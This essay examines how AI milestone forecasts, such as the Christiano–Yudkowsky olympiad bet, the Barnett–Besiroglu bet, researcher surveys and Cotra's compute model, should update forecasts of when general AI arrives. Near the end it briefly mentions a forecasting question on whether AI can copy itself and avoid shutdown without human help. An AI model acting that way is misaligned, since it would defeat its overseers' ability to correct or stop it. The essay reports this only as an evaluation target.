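In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years about how AI would develop, found a milestone on which they disagreed. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave less than an 8% chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave at least 16%. Christiano published both predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and explained in advance what each outcome should change.

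AI won gold in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. What the result was worth follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

new odds = old odds × (0.16 / 0.08) = old odds × 2

Someone who had considered the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, while someone who had favoured Christiano by nine to one should still favour him by four and a half to one. If AI had failed, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

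The factor is only two because Yudkowsky thought the medal unlikely and Christiano thought it very unlikely. A milestone can surprise nearly everyone and still do little to decide between two views if neither side expected it. The factor would have been seven if Yudkowsky's 16% were compared with the superforecasters' 2.3% on a similar question a year later.

Even a factor of two may be too much. Christiano had never worked on proving theorems by computer, and he said the bet mostly tested one particular intuition about that field. He later agreed with a commenter that doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's views would be unreasonable, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully. Their wider views about AI did not clearly imply the numbers they gave.

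Christiano's other statement is more useful for the transfer argument. He wrote that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Few forecasters have said beforehand how far a narrow milestone would move their general date, and because he did, his number can't have been chosen with hindsight. Fitted to the correlation model, his figures imply an r between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on whether the medal comes at any time before the deadline or right at the end. In the example at the start, that correlation would reduce the median from 40 years to between 27 and 32.

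He also said that he would move less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. AI won gold only in 2025 and failed on the hardest problem that year, so by his own rule the medal should have taken him somewhere short of 40%. This is one person's judgement, but he took the link between olympiad mathematics and general AI seriously, and it supports a much smaller correction than r = 0.6 would require.

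### Dates that already include the surprise

The transfer argument's conclusion is about current forecasts, but the correlation model can only correct forecasts made before the milestone. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of November 2030 for a stricter form of general AI. They already knew about the olympiad medal, the rising benchmark scores and the longer time horizons. If they had moved their dates in response, moving them again for the same reason would count the evidence twice.

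Someone who made a forecast in 2022 and hasn't revised it chose a date without knowing about these early milestones, and should probably move it earlier unless it rested on something like robotics. Anyone who argues that a forecast from 2026 is still too late has to show that the forecaster, who already knew about the milestones, gave them too little weight.

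## Whether task forecasts and general forecasts move together

If the same causes drive AI's success at specific tasks and its progress towards general AI, people who forecast tasks well should have more reliable views about general AI, and forecasters should move their dates for general AI when AI masters tasks unexpectedly early. Nobody can score those dates yet, so the available tests are indirect.

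### Accuracy and long-range beliefs in the 2022 tournament

In the 2022 tournament, the same people made short-range forecasts and estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. After 38 questions had resolved, the organisers checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave different long-term forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

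This is only weak evidence about general AI, because it concerns the risk of disaster and the institute's summary gives no correlation between accuracy and AGI dates. Many of the 38 questions covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so a forecaster could do well overall while misjudging AI. With 169 participants, a correlation also has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament could easily have missed a weaker one.

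People's views about AI risk are a poor substitute for their forecasts of when general AI will arrive. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. By the end, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed far more about what would happen afterwards. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

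The tournament's full report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the forecasters most and least concerned about AI. People who make the same short-range forecasts get the same accuracy scores, however much they disagree about 2100, which is another reason short-range accuracy might not favour either side.

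Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will check the answer soon. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the two sides really disagreed only about the long run.

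The participants in the 2023 discussions also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. Progress in many AI capabilities seemed unlikely to change their minds much. These are people's guesses about their own future reactions and could be wrong, but they suggest that early milestones alone won't settle the argument about risk.

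The tournament allows one rough comparison that involves dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters, who gave the later date, had also underestimated AI's benchmark and olympiad results by more than the experts had, as the transfer argument would lead us to expect.

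But this is a single comparison between two groups, and only about two dozen experts gave a date. "Advanced AI" was also closer to a list of narrow milestones than to HLMI. It required one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game that has delayed the resolution of the Metaculus question.

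The forecasters drew different conclusions from the two historical records. Some teams argued for earlier dates because machine learning had recently reached milestones sooner than expected. Others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had underestimated the difficulties. One team accepted that AI was beating expert predictions in specific domains, but added that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI".

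### People who expect general AI soon

The AI Digest survey at the start of 2025 allows a more direct comparison, because the same people forecast both HLMI and benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later.

People with later HLMI dates forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately than people with earlier dates, but the difference could be due to chance. This weakens the inference, which the AI Futures Project called naive, that the survey's median HLMI date of 2030 is credible because the survey did well on benchmarks. If people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks equally well, the survey's success on them is no reason to prefer 2030 to a later date.

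The comparison covers only one year and a narrow range of opinion, since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. A sample with many people who expected it in 2070 might have shown a difference.

The survey also shows that skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over to other questions about AI. The same respondents who came close on most benchmarks expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year, which it did. Forecasters could extrapolate from recent benchmark scores but had much less data on real-world effects, and forecasting general AI is more like forecasting those effects.

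### A bet about short timelines

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to turn a disagreement about general AI into a bet on narrow milestones. A forum post had put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was far too high and offered to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by a deadline.

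They accepted two bets. They staked $500 against $500 on the first, which had a deadline of 1 January 2026, and $500 against $1,500 on the second, which had a deadline of 1 January 2030. The second bet was worth making if they had more than a 25% chance of winning, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

He later reviewed the seven milestones and was shocked by how poorly he had judged nearly all of them.

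| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% would not show great competence |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would get there in time |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
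| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that washes, unloads and stacks dishes reliably at close to human speed | He still thought he had been right |
| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett first changed his mind because of the MATH benchmark. After Google's Minerva model raised the best score to about 50% in mid-2022, he downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He had relied on other people's descriptions of them as competition-level mathematics. The previous best score, 6.9%, had also come from a version of GPT-2, a fairly old model, so it understated what newer models could do. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, but moved his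 median date for AGI earlier by only a few years. He mainly concluded that the test was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

One commenter agreed that the result mostly showed what existing models could already do, but thought Barnett should still expect AGI much sooner. That seems fair, since learning that existing models are more capable than you thought is a reason to revise a forecast that started from their abilities.

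Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023. The first deadline was still more than two years away when Besiroglu conceded, so both conceded because they expected to lose. The olympiad gold came in July 2025, before that deadline.

How far Barnett's general forecast moved depends on the milestone. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, while his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the most likely single year for that transformation was around 2034, but his median was later because he allowed for wars, regulation and other possible delays.

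Another commenter argued that losing the bet should make Barnett accept the claim he had bet against, that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, but losing is too weak as evidence for that. Suppose a reader gave the claim a 10% chance of being true, and put the chance of at least two milestones being met by 2026 at 90% if the claim was true and 50% if the slower view was right. Seeing the milestones met would raise the reader's 10% only to about 17%. Barnett was never very confident that he would win, so his loss could not count heavily against his view of general AI.

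He said he had chosen benchmarks because people on both sides expected AI to do well on them before AGI arrived. That made the benchmarks neutral, but it also meant that success on them would do little to show which side was right.

### The same results and different dates

By 2025, Barnett was arguing for the earlier date in a discussion with Ege Erdil, then his colleague at Epoch AI. He expected US economic growth to exceed 5% a year in about 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected this to take 30 to 35 years or more. They agreed that AI had advanced very quickly in mathematics and programming, but disagreed about how much harder it would be to build AI that can plan sensibly, notice its own mistakes and handle everyday work.

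Erdil pointed to a puzzle in which one of sixteen files contains a password. The AI learns that if it opens an empty file, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The sensible choice is to open the last file first, but the language models he described opened files more or less at random. He took such failures as signs of a deep gap in ability, and saw no trend he could extrapolate to predict when it would close.

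Barnett agreed that models got stuck in silly loops but thought developers might fix this within a few years. Games, language and mathematics had each seemed hard until researchers found an approach that worked at scale, and he thought only one or two major areas might remain. Erdil replied that the previous decade's advances had required about a billion times more computing power, an increase developers could not easily repeat. He added that solving one problem tended to expose others.

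A puzzle like this can't settle their disagreement, because any test for a missing ability becomes another narrow milestone, and people can ask whether passing it shows the broader ability. A long record of AI doing varied work unsupervised would be better evidence for either side.

In late 2023, though, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 2064, and by 2025 he had moved that date to about 2055. He moved it partly because AI reached olympiad-gold level in mathematics in half the time he had expected. Under the correlation model, this implies a correlation of about 0.3 between his milestone and general dates, similar to the one implied by Christiano's numbers. The true correlation may be lower, because faster revenue growth also persuaded him to move his date.

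Public AGI dates vary widely, in large part because people mix up different levels of AI. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) claims that this confusion explains almost all of the spread, but Barnett and Erdil forecast the same economic event and their dates still differed by about twenty years.

Barnett and Erdil disagreed partly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and others also see only a loose connection between AI's abilities and economic growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast growth assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030. The median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050. Someone could therefore accept Barnett's view of AI's abilities and still choose a date closer to Erdil's for its economic effects.

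### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of researchers by AI Impacts and its collaborators show how forecast dates for general AI changed during a period of surprising progress. Because the surveys took place in different years, the number of years from each survey to its forecast date is a useful comparison alongside the date itself.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
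| 2016 | 2061, a wait of 45 years | 2138, a wait of 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060, a wait of 38 years | 2164, a wait of 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047, a wait of 24 years | 2116, a wait of 93 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for full automation moved 48 years earlier and the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. But the expected waits shrank by almost the same proportion, a little over a third. This is roughly what we would expect if researchers had decided that AI as a whole was advancing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

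In the earlier interval, from 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date barely changed, while the date for full automation moved 26 years further into the future and the date for the typical narrow task moved three years further. The surveys therefore support a close link between the two general dates only in the second interval, when ChatGPT had made AI's progress widely apparent.

Even then, it is unclear whether researchers changed their dates because AI could do more or because their colleagues had started to expect general AI sooner. The 2023 survey followed a year of new language models and intense public attention, including two widely signed open letters about AI risk.

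A shorter wait can also make it look as if forecasters have changed their minds when they haven't. One team in the 2022 tournament wrote that the HLMI timeline had shortened by about eight years since 2016, comparing waits of 45 and 37 years and using a slightly different figure for the 2022 survey. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier.

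Forecasters on Metaculus reacted to new AI models sooner than the surveyed researchers did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes a tournament team noting that the site's forecast date for AGI had come fifteen years closer within months in 2022. By that year, Cotra had also moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040.

### The expert panel in 2026

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, can track revisions more reliably because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (credit cards), level 8 is a technology of the century (electricity), and level 10 is the rise of humans.

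The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups revised their forecasts in the direction that recent progress would suggest, and the superforecasters, who had expected less, revised theirs more.

These participants disagreed a lot about what the year's events meant, which the average doesn't show. About three quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. The question was about AI's impact in 2040, so the answers don't show whether anyone changed when they expect AGI.

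The 2026 survey asked experts when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that assumption was 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The experts put three quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, which makes the chance by then about 60%. The overall median is therefore around 2057, though this is only approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

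The panel's date for AGI is about ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, even though the panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The panel includes economists and policy experts as well as AI researchers, so the difference may be due more to who answered than to any change of opinion.

The same survey shows that a task forecast can quickly become outdated while the forecast date for general AI remains distant. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a new result for the length of software tasks AI can complete with 80% success. It nearly matched the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

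The experts' forecasts for task length aren't very consistent with each other either. Their year-end median of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, implies that the length doubles about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. They may have expected progress to slow down, or they may have been more cautious about more distant dates. If people's forecasts for one measure don't follow a single trend over four years, we shouldn't expect a small change in that measure to move their AGI dates predictably.

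The survey closed too soon after METR's result to show how the panel reacted. The Forecasting Research Institute ran another survey in June and July 2026, but its published highlights concern AI's possible benefits and give no new AGI date. Asking the same people the AGI question again would show whether the result changed their forecasts.

### Scoring Cotra's model by its inputs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is unusual because she spelled out how measurable trends led to her date for general AI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several biological comparisons, including the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how quickly developers would get there through higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. We can already check her estimates of these trends against developers' progress, though we can't yet check the amount of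 computation required.

If C is the computation required, C₀ the amount available at the start and g the yearly growth in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, the wait in years is

t = log₁₀(C / C₀) / log₁₀(g)

Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, implied growth of about 3.6 times a year. The rate in Epoch AI's data was 10.7 times a year. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second, so a forecast starting in 2020 would move from about 2042 to 2032. The full models are more complicated but give a similar result. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

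Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled each year. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

She assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly for transformative AI than they had for image recognition, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure progress on a transformative system. Her starting point was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year.

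This was a sensible reason for caution, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. The most advanced models improved faster than those on the image task, where researchers had already made many of the easier improvements. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model. The tripling describes progress in existing kinds of AI model, so her caution could still prove right about whatever separates today's language models from general AI.

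The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. It depends on Cotra's estimate of the computation required, which nobody can check until a general system exists, and on the assumption that enough computation will produce one. But the exercise shows that when a forecaster specifies how a trend affects the date, we can calculate how much to correct the date for an error in the trend, without averaging in unrelated errors.

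The tournament's organisers used the model to check whether superforecasters' narrower forecasts agreed with their general ones. They entered the superforecasters' predictions for some of the inputs and kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, this gave about a 20% chance that the computation for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050. Superforecasters gave almost the same probability, 20.5%, when asked directly whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed.

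The forecasts no longer agreed under another definition of transformative AI. Superforecasters' inputs implied about a 35% chance of having enough computation to train a powerful system by 2070. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 3.8% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year by then, which is a much more demanding definition. Forecasts of the parts can therefore match a general forecast closely or differ from it by a factor of about nine, depending on how general AI is defined.

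### Questions that come due by 2030

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight. It plans to compare both with accuracy in 2050. Some of the 2030 questions concern spending on computer research, employment in rich countries and the software industry's share of the American economy, so they will test forecasts of AI's wider effects as well as its abilities.

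The question about general AI is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the tournament's five AI specialists gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. Both groups think he probably won't, but that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so it would provide almost no evidence about whose view of general AI is better.

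One of the most useful questions for the 2023 discussion group is whether METR or a similar organisation will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues report that an answer of no would make the worried group less worried, and that real demonstrations of such abilities would influence the sceptics more than theoretical arguments.

LEAP's members have also given dates for milestones that others can check, including 2030 for AI completing eight-hour software tasks. If AI reaches that milestone in 2027, their forecast will be another task forecast that was too late. It will be more informative to see how much the same people then change their AGI dates, and whether those who change them most forecast the remaining questions more accurately.
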